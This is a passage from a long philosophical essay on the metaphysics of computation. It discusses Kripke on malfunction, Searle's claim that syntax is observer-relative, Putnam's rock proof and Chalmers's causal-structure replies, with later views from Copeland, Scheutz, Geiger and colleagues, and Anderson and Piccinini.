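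Stabler could avoid the word "normal" by listing physical conditions, for example that the copper stays in its present state and nobody cuts it. If the wire fails at eleven only because each pulse wears it down a little, a wire that stayed in its present state would carry eleven. This fact about copper favours identity over quidentity, and we can state it without mentioning either. Critics can ask why we should imagine the wire without wear, since wear is as physical as conduction. Still, this seems a partial success, because once we have chosen the mappings and the conditions, physics determines what the wire would do.

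The eight-bit adder has only 65,536 pairs of inputs, and Stabler's definition requires the mapping to cover every number for which f has a value. So the adder cannot compute addition on all the whole numbers, however long it runs in perfect condition, but it can compute addition modulo 256. Likewise, by this definition the flawed Pentium computes its own peculiar version of division. These are sensible answers about what the machines do. But on this account the Pentium made no mistake, since it was in good condition and computed its function perfectly. To say that it was wrong, we have to compare it with a function it did not compute. Stabler's definition can weaken Kripke's claim that physics leaves open which function a machine computes, but not his claim about malfunction.

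### Lewis and natural functions

Another reply is that a machine computes the simplest function that its outputs roughly fit, which would seem to favour multiplication over nultiplication. Kripke answers that nobody has worked out the required measure of simplicity. He also sees a danger of circularity in relying on a human measure, because the sceptic could ask how we should interpret that measure too.

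Burgess suggests that followers of the philosopher David Lewis could do better. Lewis held that some distinctions are natural, meaning they are part of how the world is divided up, whatever anyone thinks. Burgess compares them to the planes along which a crystal tends to split. A diamond cutter's small, inexact tap can split a stone along such a plane, and our few imperfect calculations might similarly be enough to pick out multiplication. Burgess himself can only respond with an "incredulous stare", which Lewis said was a common reaction to his metaphysics, and he wonders whether Kripke has a more substantial answer.

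Even if we accept natural distinctions, they do not settle the cases above. Addition modulo 256 is standard mathematics, and it is hard to see why ordinary addition would be a more natural description of the adder. People also sometimes want a machine to compute the less natural function. Suppose a shop charges a tenth of the price for postage on orders below £50 and nothing on larger ones. The program that calculates the postage follows one rule up to a certain number and gives zero after that, like nultiplication. If a machine were always supposed to compute the most natural function that roughly fits its outputs, this program might be malfunctioning whenever someone placed a large order.

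Lewis's followers need not say this, because in the version that Burgess describes, natural distinctions determine what is right only together with facts about us. The shopkeeper's decision would then outweigh the simplicity of the other rule. This makes the reply more plausible, but turns it into a theory of how people manage to mean multiplication. It could explain why a designer's intention is definite, but it doesn't help with a machine that fell from the sky, which has no designer.

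### Baker: dependent on minds and real

Even if Kripke is right that the physical facts about a chip do not make it faulty, malfunctions may still be real and not just a way of talking. The philosopher Lynne Rudder Baker (2009) argues that they are real in *The Metaphysics of Malfunction*. She thinks malfunctions are like debts. Nobody could be in debt in a world without beliefs and intentions, but people really are in debt. In her view, philosophers go wrong when they treat independence from minds as the test of what exists.

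On Baker's definition, an artefact malfunctions when a competent operator tries to use it for its intended function, in the conditions it was designed for, and it fails even though the function is physically possible to perform. A car without petrol is not malfunctioning, and neither is a computer used by a two-year-old. The Marquis of Worcester's wheel did not malfunction when it failed to turn for ever, because perpetual motion is physically impossible.

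The definition gives reasonable results for the computers. The Pentium malfunctioned because of a design defect. Whether the adder malfunctioned depends on what its makers planned for. If they designed it only for sums up to 255, someone who enters 200 and 100 is using it outside the intended conditions, and the output of 44 is no more a malfunction than the car's failure to start.

Baker goes further and claims that artefacts are objects over and above the particles that make them up. She says that something went out of existence when the space shuttle *Columbia* broke apart in 2003. Her opponents, among whom she counts Lewis, think the particles were only rearranged. She objects that no arrangement of particles is a malfunction apart from our concepts and interests. But her opponents could agree, and say that the shuttle malfunctioned because of both how its particles moved and what the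 engineers wanted from it. We can therefore accept that malfunctions are real without accepting her view of objects.

Baker's point about reality is convincing and compatible with Kripke's argument. Kripke holds that malfunction is not a property a machine has as a physical object. Malfunction could still be a real relation between the machine and the people who made it.

### What follows for brains

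The relation to people is the problem for a functionalist. If you say that thirteen times fourteen is 172, you have made a mistake. The functionalist wants to explain this by the program your brain runs, but what happened in your brain is a mistake only if that program is for multiplication, and no engineer has written a manual specifying that it is. Baker's definition doesn't help here, because it requires an intended function and she sets biological function aside.

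The functionalist could give up the idea that brains malfunction, and say that your brain runs whatever program fits everything it does, including what we call errors. That program would exist without a designer, but 172 would then be the correct output of a strange program, and we could no longer distinguish multiplying badly from doing something else well. Most functionalists will prefer to look for a standard that needs no designer, such as one based on natural selection.

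Burgess also doubts that the argument applies to every kind of functionalism. Kripke thought it would carry over to Lewis's version, which defines a mental state by its typical causes and effects rather than by a program, but Burgess cannot see how. If "typical" just means "usual", we can find out what typically causes a belief by counting cases, without first deciding what the brain is supposed to do. Kripke's supporters would have to show that "typical" means "when everything is working properly", and Burgess finds no argument for this in the lecture.

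If a designer is a physical object too, anyone who relies on designers must also explain what makes it true that she means addition and not quaddition. She might say that adding two numbers means putting two heaps of marbles together and counting them. *Kripke's paradox and the Church–Turing thesis* (Sprevak 2008) reports Kripke's reply that the sceptic can ask whether by "count" she meant "quount". Quounting a heap is the same as counting it, unless someone formed the heap by combining two others, one of which had 57 or more marbles. In that case the answer is 5.

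Ramos-Díaz thinks that the regress must stop with the human mind, and infers that the mind is not wholly physical. He argues that people plainly follow definite rules in logic and mathematics, and that a person could not even state the argument for the opposite view without doing so. But someone could reason well enough to state an argument even if no fact settled which rule she was following for every number, however large. Ramos-Díaz needs there to be such a fact, and the sceptic in Kripke's 1982 book denies that there is one.

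## Searle: symbols and functions are assigned by users

While Kripke asked which program a machine is running, Searle asked whether it runs any program at all independently of its users. He argued against cognitive scientists who held that the brain is a digital computer, a view he called cognitivism. He first gave the argument in his 1990 presidential address to the American Philosophical Association, then reprinted it almost word for word as a chapter of *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992).

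### The argument about syntax

Searle starts from Alan Turing's definition of computation. A Turing machine follows a table of instructions that tell it when to replace a 0 on its tape with a 1, replace a 1 with a 0, or move one square along. But if you open a home computer, you find no tape and no 0s and 1s, only voltages that somebody treats as 0s and 1s. Other things would do as well. Ned Block described logic gates made of cats, mice and cheese, and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn suggested a flock of pigeons trained to peck as a Turing machine. In steps, the argument is:

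1. On the standard definition, to compute is to manipulate symbols according to rules, so the definition is syntactic.
2. Physics does not define "symbol" or "same symbol". Each symbol is a physical thing, such as an ink mark or a voltage, but being a symbol is not a physical feature like mass.
3. So nobody discovers computation in the physics of an object. People assign it, by using, programming or interpreting physical events as symbols.
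4. So nobody could discover that the brain is a digital computer by its own nature, although anyone could give it a computational interpretation.

Searle thinks the claim that the brain is a computer has no clear sense, and so "does not get up to the level of falsehood".

In the Chinese Room argument, Searle took the symbols for granted and meant to show that running a program is not enough for understanding. According to Preston's *From Observer-Relativity to Assignment-Dependence*, Searle's argument about syntax is supposed to show that computation is not necessary for thought either.

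Defenders of cognitivism liked the examples of computers built from pigeons or cheese, because they seemed to show that a mind could run on any material. Searle thinks the examples should have worried them. He contrasts computers with carburettors, which can be brass or steel but are defined by a physical effect that limits what they can be made of. The contrast is less sharp than he suggests, since being a computer also puts physical demands on the pigeons, which would have to peck in the right order. Searle's answer has to be that meeting those demands produces only a pattern of pecks, which is not yet a computation.

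### The wall that runs WordStar

Searle's best-known example is the wall behind his back. He says it is running WordStar, an early word processor, because some pattern in the movements of its molecules has the same structure as the program. He adds that a big enough wall would be running every program, including any that the brain runs. This is a triviality argument like Putnam's, though Putnam offered a proof and Searle only asserts the result.

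Most replies to Searle concern the wall. For example, philosophers who think causal structure settles what an object computes say that the wall would not have gone through the right states if the input had been different. Searle expected this reply, and thought a stricter definition of computation, perhaps one requiring causal relations between the program's states, could probably rule the wall out. But he called this "no help", because the voltages in a laptop that met the stricter definition would still be 0s and 1s only relative to the people who treat them that way. He also allowed that scientists might discover a pattern of events in his brain with the same structure as vi, the text editor on his computer, but in his view the pattern would be a computation only if somebody gave it that role.

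In *Multiple Realization and the Computational Mind*, Schweizer (2011) agrees with Searle that computation is not intrinsic to physical systems, but allows for restrictions on which mappings count. This shows that someone can accept the claim about observers without the claim about the wall. One of Schweizer's examples is a pocket calculator that takes numbers of up to six digits, and so cannot add a million to a million. He regards it as an approximation to the rule for addition, and says that how close an approximation has to be depends on our purposes. This is a good reason to think that people decide whether to call the calculator an adder, but it doesn't show that they decide whether it has symbols.

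### What a program explains

A cognitivist could give up the word "computation" and say that she needs only the pattern, provided it explains how people think. Searle replies that a pattern by itself explains very little. We can infer that something caused it, and we can predict its later stages from its earlier ones. He points to a 1959 study of the frog's eye, which describes nerve fibres that fire when the edge of an object moves into view and stops. Nobody objects that the study describes only the hardware and that we still need to find the frog's program.

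Searle admits that we can explain what a machine does by naming its program. For example, pressing a key has a certain effect because the machine is running the text editor vi rather than emacs. He thinks such explanations work because they refer to the person who programmed the machine, just as we can explain why a book opens with a remark about happy families by saying that the book is Tolstoy's *Anna Karenina* and not Dostoevsky's *The Brothers Karamazov*.

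This is not very convincing. The programmer explains how the machine got into its present state, but if lightning had put it into the same state, pressing the key would have had the same effect. Searle could reply that the voltages cause everything the machine does. But the metal and the petrol cause everything a carburettor does, and he does not conclude that being a carburettor explains nothing. Endicott also points out in *Searle, Syntax, and Observer Relativity* that the argument about causes depends on the earlier one. Searle denies that 0s and 1s have causal powers because he thinks they exist only in the eye of the beholder.

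### An interpreter inside the brain

If symbols need an interpreter, an ordinary computer has one in its user. But if the brain is a computer, Searle asks, "who is the user?" He applies the question to the neuroscientist David Marr's theory of vision, in which the brain computes a three-dimensional description of the scene from the two-dimensional image on the retina. Somebody would have to read that description. A neuroscientist could read it from outside, but people could see before there were neuroscientists. A reader inside the brain would have to understand the description, and understanding is part of what the theory was meant to explain. If the inner reader understands by computing, it needs another reader inside it, and so on. Philosophers call this inner reader a homunculus, Latin for "little man".

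Cognitivists usually reply, following Dennett, that we can replace the homunculus, or little man, with stupider ones until none is left. Searle illustrates this with a computer that multiplies six by eight. The top homunculus can multiply. We replace him with others who can only add, and those with others who can only follow simple rules for binary digits. The ones at the bottom only switch between 0 and 1, which a piece of metal can do.

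Searle objects that the bottom level still contains 0s and 1s, and that a piece of metal flipping between two positions is not a symbol for anyone. Dennett's strategy explains how a clever process can consist of stupid steps, but Searle is asking what makes the steps symbolic. His objection is fair if symbols need an interpreter. Endicott argues that this premise needs defending, since a mind might have symbols without interpreting them. The regress therefore shows what follows if computation depends on observers, and blocks one way of avoiding the conclusion, but it is not separate evidence that computation does depend on them.

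Searle makes one exception, for a person who consciously works through a long division. The rules she follows actually explain what she writes, and nobody else has to interpret it, so for Searle the regress ends with a conscious person. Kripke's sceptic would still ask what makes her calculation division.

### Screwdrivers, hearts and money

Searle (1995), in *The Construction of Social Reality*, extended the argument about symbols to functions of every kind. Kroes (2003) explains this part of the book in *Screwdriver Philosophy*. A screwdriver's mass and chemical composition do not depend on what anyone thinks, but it is a screwdriver only because people use it as one, made it to be one or regard it as one. Searle says that all functions depend on people in this way, including those of natural organs.

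This is consistent with his earlier statement that hearts intrinsically pump blood, which was about what hearts do rather than what they are for. A diseased heart is still supposed to pump even when it cannot. Searle thinks the "supposed to" comes from us, because we take it for granted that survival is good. When a dinosaur's heart stopped, its blood stopped flowing and it died, but on this view the heart malfunctioned only by a standard that biologists applied much later.

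A weakness of Searle's view is that biologists assign functions even to the organs of creatures they want to kill. A doctor treating a patient for tapeworm will say that the worm's hooks are for gripping the gut wall, though she places no value on the worm's survival. Searle could reply that she adopts survival as a standard without endorsing it. But why survival is the right standard for the worm may depend on facts about worms themselves. Philosophers who base functions on natural selection or self-maintenance try to identify those facts.

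With tools, it is unclear whose assignment of function counts. Searle notes that you can turn a screw with a coin, although a coin is not a screwdriver. Kroes objects that Searle's account does not explain why it isn't one. The coin has the right physical features, and somebody is using it as a screwdriver. Perhaps the designer's intention matters more than the user's, but Searle gives no reason why it should. Whose intention counts affects what we call a malfunction. If the coin slips out of the screw, we don't say that the coin has malfunctioned. The Pentium raised the same difficulty, because its designers and its customers judged it by different standards.

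Searle thinks functions depend on people, but he does not think they are a matter of opinion. He distinguishes whether a fact depends on people from whether people can know it objectively. The judgement that Rembrandt was a better artist than Rubens is subjective, because its truth depends on the attitudes of those who make it. But you can be wrong about whether the paper in your pocket is a five-dollar bill, so that judgement is objective, even though dollars exist only because people treat certain pieces of paper as money. Searle puts computation in the same class as money, so a bank clerk who says that the payroll program has crashed is making an objective claim that a colleague can check.

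### Users who encode and decode

Horsman, Stepney and colleagues (2013), in *When does a physical system compute?*, also hold that computation requires a user. They say a physical system computes when a user relies on it to predict the outcome of an abstract process, such as a division. In one of their examples, a person splits a £50 restaurant bill between six friends. She turns the problem into 50 ÷ 6 and types it into her phone, which is the encoding. The phone's circuits change state according to physical laws, and she reads the display as a number, which is the decoding. She relies on a well-tested theory of how the phone works instead of doing the division herself. Without encoding and decoding, the phone would only be a physical system changing state.

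The account excludes the wall. To find WordStar in the wall's molecules, someone would have to observe what the molecules did and then choose a mapping to fit, so she would learn nothing new from the wall. *Physical Computing* (2022) warns that the account risks the same problems as Putnam's mappings. The requirement of prediction seems to avoid those problems, because a mapping chosen afterwards predicts nothing.

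Horsman and colleagues treat whether there is a user as an objective matter. If you watch a student with a calculator, you can test the hypothesis that she is entering problems and reading off answers. If a cat walks across a keyboard and happens to type a program that solves a differential equation, the hypothesis that the cat is solving the equation is a poor one, because cats cannot encode differential equations.

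They also accept that no computation takes place if the user leaves before the decoding. They compare this to Egyptian hieroglyphs, which they think were only potentially a communication during the centuries when nobody could read them. The claim is hard to accept for computers. Suppose two phones go through the same steps, but the owner of one drops it in a river before looking at the screen. It is more natural to say that her phone worked out the answer and nobody read it.

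The largest difference from Searle is that the user need not be human or conscious. In *When does a control system compute?*, Horsman, Stepney and colleagues (2026) report their earlier conclusion that a bacterium can be the user of its own signalling. They also argue that a centrifugal governor computes. This device has two spinning balls that swing outwards as a steam engine speeds up, which reduces the flow of steam. They argue that the governor's user is the engine, which they call a proxy for the engineer who designed it.

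If the engineer is really the user, Searle could agree. The bacterium is a harder case for him, because it has no engineer. If it can encode and decode for itself, the regress can end with something that has no mind, and a brain might compute for the animal it belongs to. Searle would presumably say that the bacterium contains only chemistry, which we describe as signalling. Horsman and colleagues therefore support his view that computers need users, but not his conclusion about brains.

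### A chess program that drives lights

The computer scientist Terry Winograd and Fernando Flores also tied computation to human activity, in *Understanding Computers and Cognition* (1986). Bishop and Nasuto describe one of their examples, a type of program first written to operate on symbols unrelated to pictures. When people displayed the contents of the computer's memory as points on a screen, they saw regular patterns that no programmer had planned. One such program could be said to draw a circle, although the idea of a circle played no part in its design. Winograd and Flores say an observer supplies this description afterwards.

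Bishop's own example, from 2002, is a program that plays chess against a human opponent. An artist could connect the same program to a strip of coloured lamps, one for each square of the board, so that the piece on each square determines its lamp's colour. The program would then be part of an art installation instead of a chess game. Bishop and Nasuto conclude that there is no fact about what the program is doing apart from the human practices around it.

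The example does not support so strong a conclusion. It starts from the assumption that the same program is running in both rooms, so at least the program stays the same when its purpose changes. A patient visitor to the installation might even notice that the colours always changed according to the rules of chess. The lamps therefore illustrate Searle's view of functions well, but they give little support to his view of symbols.

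### Three senses of "intrinsic"

Searle's main argument is that physics does not define symbols, so people assign them. He expresses both claims by saying that syntax is not "intrinsic to physics". Endicott complains that Searle uses "intrinsic" in three senses. It can mean that we can define a feature in physical terms, that the physical facts determine it, or that it is real and not merely "as if".

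If "intrinsic" means definable in physical terms, the premise is true. A turning gear and an electric pulse can both carry a one, and no physical definition covers every way of doing it. But it doesn't follow that computation depends on observers. White, in *Observer Relativity, Physical Properties and Computation*, points out that many sciences need their own vocabulary even though what they describe doesn't depend on an observer. In DNA, each group of three bases stands for a particular amino acid. Nothing in the nature of the bases requires that amino acid, so the code could have been different, yet cells were using it to build proteins long before there were biologists. Searle could say that the cell contains only chemistry and that "code" is our word for it, but he would then need some reason other than the lack of a physical definition.

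If "intrinsic" means real, the premise is that symbols are not really there, which is what Searle set out to prove. This sense also fits badly with his view that a five-dollar bill is really money and not just something that behaves as if it were.

The argument is strongest if "intrinsic" means determined by the physical facts. If the physical facts about a circuit don't determine which symbols it contains, something outside the circuit must, and users are the obvious candidates. The premise is clearly true of the labels, because engineers can call the high voltage 1 or 0 without changing how the circuit behaves. Preston bases his version of the argument on this. He thinks "observer-relative" is a bad name, because a computer does not stop computing when nobody is looking at it. In his view, the computing depends on somebody having at some time assigned the digits to the voltages, much as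 a central bank once gave a certain kind of paper its value. Endicott had objected that some ways of treating a thing are correct. Preston illustrates the objection with the adults at a conference, whom it is correct to treat as adults, but answers that neither way of labelling the voltages is correct until somebody chooses one.

Preston infers that nothing in nature computes in the sense that our machines do, since nobody has labelled the states of a brain. We could decide to extend the word to brains, but that would not be a discovery about them. This is right if computing requires labels. A cognitivist can reply that it requires only that the device itself respond differently to two ranges of voltage, whatever anyone calls them. People choose the names 0 and 1, but it is much less obvious that they choose how the circuit responds.

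## The view that causal structure settles what is computed

David Chalmers holds that a physical system implements a computation when the system's causal structure mirrors the computation's formal structure, whether or not anyone interprets it that way. To defend this view, he has to explain why a rock does not compute everything, because Putnam offered a proof in 1988 that a rock computes a great deal.

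### Putnam's proof

The proof is in an appendix to Putnam's book *Representation and Reality*, and Chalmers quotes its main steps in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (1996). It concerns automata that change state without any input, unlike a turnstile, which needs a coin or a push. Putnam's example alternates between two states, A and B, so over seven steps it goes ABABABA. He sets out to show that any ordinary object, such as a rock, goes through the same steps between 12:00 and 12:07.

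1. The rock is never in exactly the same total physical state twice. Light and gravity reach it from its surroundings, and Putnam argues that some source among them acts as a natural clock, so that something in the rock is always different.
2. Divide the seven minutes into seven intervals. Let s1 be the collection of all the total states that the rock passes through in the first minute, s2 the collection for the second minute, and so on up to s7. Since no total state repeats, no two collections overlap.
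3. Define a physical state a as "s1 or s3 or s5 or s7", and a physical state b as "s2 or s4 or s6".
4. Map a to A and b to B.

| Minute starting at | 12:00 | 12:01 | 12:02 | 12:03 | 12:04 | 12:05 | 12:06 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The rock is in | s1 | s2 | s3 | s4 | s5 | s6 | s7 |
| This counts as | a | b | a | b | a | b | a |
| The automaton is in | A | B | A | B | A | B | A |

The rock has now gone through ABABABA. The same method works for any other automaton without inputs. For ABCABCA, we would define A as "s1 or s4 or s7", B as "s2 or s5" and C as "s3 or s6".

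Putnam's mapping works because the rock is never in the same physical state twice, so he can assign each new state whichever letter comes next. If the rock had been in the same state in the second and third minutes, that state would have had to count as both B and A. Putnam also has to be free to group physical states as he likes, even if they share nothing but the letter he gives them. And he tests the mapping only against what the rock actually did in those seven minutes.

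Chalmers rejects the objections that "s1 or s3 or s5 or s7" is not a real state and that its meaning changes with the time of day. The times only help us pick out certain arrangements of particles, and if the rock had one of those arrangements at midnight, it would be in state a at midnight. He also doubts that there is an objective line between natural and unnatural states that could rule out such groupings, and he objects to the test instead.

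### What would have happened otherwise

Suppose an automaton's table specifies that state B follows state A, and that a and b are the rock's corresponding physical states. Putnam thinks the rock satisfies this rule if b came after a each time a occurred. Chalmers thinks the rule also requires that the system would go into b if it were in a, however it had got there. He compares this with the law of gravity. If two bodies attracted each other only between 12:00 and 12:07 today, because of unusual conditions, nobody would call that a law.

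Even the steps the rock did go through don't meet this standard. If a cloud had covered the sun at 12:03, the rock would have cooled, and its particles might have taken up an arrangement outside all seven collections. Putnam argued that being in state a does cause the rock to go into state b, since a mathematically omniscient being could work out the later states from the present one, given the conditions at the rock's surface throughout. Chalmers replies that this being can't use the conditions during the next minute, which include the cloud, because the question is whether the rock's present state leads to b without relying on them.

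The rock also lacks the steps in the table that the run never used. Suppose the table has two more states, with D following C and A following D. Putnam's run includes neither C nor D, so his method gives them no physical counterparts. We could pick an arrangement that the rock was never in and call it C, but we would have no reason to think it would lead to D. Putnam has matched the rock to only one run of the automaton, and the table also specifies what happens in states that the run never reached.

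Putnam had considered a different objection, that b might have come about even if the rock had not been in a. He dismissed it because philosophers judge such claims by asking which possible worlds are most similar to ours, and he found this notion of similarity too vague. Chalmers's condition requires that the system go from a to b in all situations in which it is in a, "or perhaps most", which doesn't involve judging how similar those situations are to the actual one.

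### A rock with a clock and a dial

Chalmers then shows that a slightly better-equipped rock can meet his condition. It needs a clock, meaning a part that reliably goes through a series of different states whatever happens around it, and he suggests that radioactive decay might provide one. It also needs a dial, which is a part that stays in whatever position someone puts it in. Marks on the surface would do. Here is how such a rock implements the four-state table above, in which A and B alternate, D follows C, and A follows D:

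| | Tick 1 | Tick 2 | Tick 3 | Tick 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dial at 1 | A | B | A | B |
| Dial at 2 | C | D | A | B |

Each cell is a physical state of the rock, and the letter is the computational state we map it to. If the dial is at 1, the rock goes through ABAB. If someone had set the dial to 2 at the start, the rock would have gone through CDAB. Because the clock ticks reliably, every cell leads to a cell with the correct next letter. The rock therefore satisfies every line of the table, provided the clock never runs out. For a longer table, we add more dial positions.

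Chalmers accepts that any object with a clock and a dial implements every automaton without inputs, because the tables of such automata contain only lines of states that end in loops, and a clock can match any of those. This is a large concession, because it means that an appeal to what would have happened does not by itself answer Putnam. Chalmers concludes that automata without inputs are the wrong way to describe a mind. A wind-up toy or a videotape of someone's life could also go through a fixed series of states, but a person would have done something different if the world had been different. Chalmers argues that this holds even for someone who is blind, deaf and paralysed, because signals reaching her visual cortex would still change what happened next, so we can count those signals as inputs.

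The clock is not enough to implement an automaton that takes inputs, because its ticking does not depend on them. A turnstile, for example, must respond differently to a coin and a push. Putnam knew that his theorem did not extend to automata with inputs. He argued instead that any system that gives the right outputs for its inputs implements every automaton with that pattern of inputs and outputs. If so, functionalism would be no better than behaviourism, the view that having a mind is only a matter of being disposed to behave in certain ways.

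Chalmers imagines two machines to see what is wrong with Putnam's claim. One outputs 0 whatever number it receives. The other calculates at length whether the number is prime, then outputs 0 either way. Only the second seems to test for primes. But Chalmers finds that the first machine also implements the prime-tester's automaton if we add a dial and a device that records every input. Each series of inputs leaves a different record, and we can map each record to the state the prime-tester would be in after that series. This mapping holds for all possible inputs, not just the actual ones. Chalmers calls the result counterintuitive and doesn't see how to avoid it while each state of the automaton is a single item with no structure.

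### States made of parts

His solution is the combinatorial-state automaton, in which each state is a list of values, one for each of several parts. The table specifies how the next value of each part depends on the present values and the input. A system that implements the automaton must have a separate physical region for each part.

A three-digit binary counter, for example, goes from 000 to 001, 010, 011 and so on up to 111, then back to 000. The last digit changes at every step, the middle digit changes if the last one is 1, and the first digit changes if both of the others are 1.

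If we treat the eight numbers as eight states without structure, they form only a loop, which a clock hand moving round a dial marked 0 to 7 implements. If we treat them as combinations of three digits, we need three parts, such as three levers that are up for 1 and down for 0. Someone might try to find the digits in the clock hand by saying the last digit is 1 when the hand is at 1, 3, 5 or 7, and the middle digit is 1 when it is at 2, 3, 6 or 7. This repeats Putnam's trick, and Chalmers blocks it by requiring a separate region for each digit, since the same hand would have to represent all three. He admits that without this requirement the new kind of automaton would be as easy to implement as the old one.

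The levers must also respond correctly to arrangements we set by hand. If we set them to 010, the next arrangement must be 011, with only the last lever moving. If we had set them to 011, all three would have to move, to give 100.

There are eight arrangements, and a table could assign any of the eight as the successor to each. That makes 8⁸, or 16,777,216, possible tables, of which the counter is one. We have some freedom in the mapping, because we can choose which lever is which digit (six ways) and whether up means 1 or 0 for each lever (eight ways). But that gives only 48 mappings, compared with 40,320 if we could name the eight arrangements as we pleased. The number of tables grows far faster than the number of mappings:

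| Levers | Arrangements | Possible tables | Mappings, lever by lever |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 256 | 8 |
| 3 | 8 | 16,777,216 | 48 |
| 4 | 16 | about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | 384 |
| 10 | 1,024 | a number with 3,083 digits | about 3.7 billion |

In *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition* (2012, written in 1993), Chalmers imagines an automaton with 1,000 parts, each with ten possible values. The automaton has 10¹⁰⁰⁰ possible states. To implement it, a system must satisfy at least that many conditions, each specifying which of the 10¹⁰⁰⁰ states must come next. Chalmers thinks it absurd that a wall would do this by chance, but he admits that he cannot rule it out, since for all we know every proton has an infinitely rich internal structure.

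These numbers make the case look a little stronger than it is. A lever has two positions, but a region of a wall has an enormous number of physical states, and Chalmers lets us group the states within each region however we like. He found that this leaves a loophole. Suppose that at every step each part of a three-part machine records the previous contents of all three parts. The contents of each part then identify the machine's whole history, and we can once again assign whatever values the table needs. But the contents triple in length at every step. After a hundred steps they would be about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times as long as at the start, and the machine would soon be larger than the known universe.

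No real object could be such a machine, so the loophole does not revive the claim that a wall computes. Chalmers still thinks the machine should not count as an implementation even in principle, but he did not find a condition that excludes it. He suggested, among other things, that a single uniform mechanism should underlie each step in the table. He also worries that his requirement of separate regions may be too strict, because ordinary computers with virtual memory move a value from place to place as space becomes free.

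### Copeland on the WordStar wall

Chalmers's conditions rule out Searle's wall. The philosopher Jack Copeland (1996), in *What is computation?*, also explains how anyone could have thought that the wall was running WordStar. Scheutz (1998), in *Do Walls Compute After All?*, describes how the mapping between computer and wall is constructed. We run WordStar on a real computer and record the contents of every register at each step. Then we pair each register with a part of the wall, and label the state of that part at each moment with whatever the register contained at the corresponding step, so that the labels match the WordStar run exactly.

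Copeland objects that all the computing took place in the computer. We made up the labels after the fact, they cover only the period of the recording, and they don't show what the wall would have done otherwise. He calls an interpretation "honest" only if its labels were not made up afterwards and it also gets the machine's behaviour right in cases that did not arise.

The second of these conditions seems to matter more. An archaeologist who found an ancient calculating device might work out what its wheels stood for only after watching it run. Her mapping would still be good if it kept working when she set the wheels to new numbers. The wall's labels, by contrast, would fail as soon as the recording ended.

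Scheutz thinks Copeland's conditions still count too many things as computing. He treats the surface of an object as its input, labels its state, minute by minute, with whatever input the automaton receives next, and then labels the interior to match. In his view the labelling is not done after the fact, because the method covers every possible series of inputs. He adds that the condition about other cases is "vacuously satisfied", because each labelling applies to only one series. But if we need a new labelling for every series, nothing in the object distinguishes one input from another, which is the fault Copeland found in the wall.

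Scheutz has a better point about real machines. A PC stops working in a strong magnetic field, so it too fails to do what its table requires in some circumstances. Chalmers allows for a restriction to exclude extraordinary circumstances, but we would then have to decide which circumstances are extraordinary for a PC. As with Stabler's "normal operation", we can list physical conditions instead, such as a maximum magnetic field strength. Whether the PC follows its table under those conditions does not depend on anyone's interests.

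Schweizer regards his six-digit calculator as only approximating addition. He argues that there is no principled place to draw the line, because a single run on a single input is just the extreme case of an approximation. But the calculator also has its own finite table, which stops at six digits, and it does more than approximate that table.

Schweizer also thinks that Chalmers's causal condition is too strong. When someone works through a Turing machine's instructions with pencil and paper, sketching the tape at each step, one sketch does not cause the next. She draws each sketch by understanding the instructions and choosing to follow them. Chalmers can reply that the system consists of the person and the paper together. If she had seen a different sketch, she would have drawn the next one differently, and his condition requires only that kind of dependence. Chalmers says the same about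 the marks on paper in Searle's Chinese Room.

### Testing a mapping by intervention

We can test Chalmers's condition in practice if we can set the parts of a system ourselves. In an intervention, we set a part to a chosen state and observe what changes. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, use interventions to define implementation for artificial neural networks, where researchers can set any unit to any value.

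Their example is a small circuit with four inputs, each 0 or 1. One gate gives 1 if the first two inputs are the same, and a second gate does this for the other two. A final gate gives 1 if the first two gates give the same output. They compare the circuit with a neural network of thirteen units, in which each of the first two gates corresponds to a pair of units rather than a single unit. One unit in the pair measures how far the first input exceeds the second, and the other measures how far the second exceeds the first, so the two units have equal values exactly when the inputs are equal.

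Suppose the inputs are 1, 0, 1, 0. The inputs differ within each pair, so the first two gates both give 0. They agree, so the final output is 1. If we force the second gate to 1, the gates disagree and the output changes to 0. If the network implements the circuit, setting the corresponding two units to equal values must also change the network's output, and it does. Geiger and colleagues require this match for a whole family of interventions. A record of the network's outputs could not provide this evidence, because a network could give the same outputs with nothing inside it that corresponds to the gates.

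We can use the test to check whether a mapping holds, but Geiger and colleagues note that it leaves open which mappings we should admit. In *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, Kanai and Ma (2026) would admit only those that group physical states by differences that affect how the system itself behaves. They accept that an observer might invent a code that tracks a computation across all the relevant inputs, as happened with the lazy machine and its record. They would call that an implementation, but they deny that the computation belongs to the system unless the divisions between its states also belong to it.

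### A stricter mapping account

In their book *The Physical Signature of Computation* (2024), the engineer Neal Anderson and the philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini try to say exactly which groupings are legitimate. Their *Introductory Remarks on The Physical Signature of Computation* explains the central condition, which is that physical states must carry the same information about the computation as the computational states they map onto, "neither more nor less". They call this condition physical-computational equivalence and their theory the robust mapping account.

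The rock with a clock and a dial shows how the condition works. In its table, A can follow either B or D, so if we know only that the automaton is in A, we cannot tell which state it was in before. But if we know that the physical state is "tick 3, dial at 2", which counts as A, we can tell that the automaton started in C and has just been in D. The physical state therefore carries more information about the computation than A does. In an electronic counter, by contrast, a wire that carries a 1 is near 5 volts however it got there. The chip around the wire may still be warm from earlier steps, so the condition has to apply to the wires that hold the digits, not to the whole chip.

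Chalmers had doubted that anyone could draw this line between groupings. Kersten (2026) reports in a review of the book, *Neal Anderson & Gualtiero Piccinini, The Physical Signature of Computation*, that Anderson and Piccinini reject a construction like Chalmers's because it violates their condition. They grade computational descriptions by strength. A description is weak if the states map and the steps follow from physical laws, robust if the information also matches, and strong if an agent could also use the system to compute. Implementation requires only a robust description, so a system can compute without being useful to anyone.

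Anderson and Piccinini are also stricter than Chalmers about simple cases, and conclude that some physical systems do not compute at all. Chalmers accepts that every object implements some automaton, even if only one with a single state, and does not consider this a problem. In his view, a stomach implements various computations, but they are not what makes it digest, because a computer could carry out the same computations without digesting anything.

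In *Who's Afraid of Unlimited Pancomputationalism?*, a commentary on the book, the philosopher André Curtis-Trudel questions whether we need to exclude the rock. He argues that even if every object performed every computation, scientists could have principled reasons for using one computational description of an object and not another. This may be enough for a scientist who wants a useful description of the brain, but it would not help a computational functionalist. If the rock performed the same computation as a brain, she would have to accept that the rock had a mind, whether or not anyone had a reason to describe it as performing that computation.

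### The right table and the table it follows

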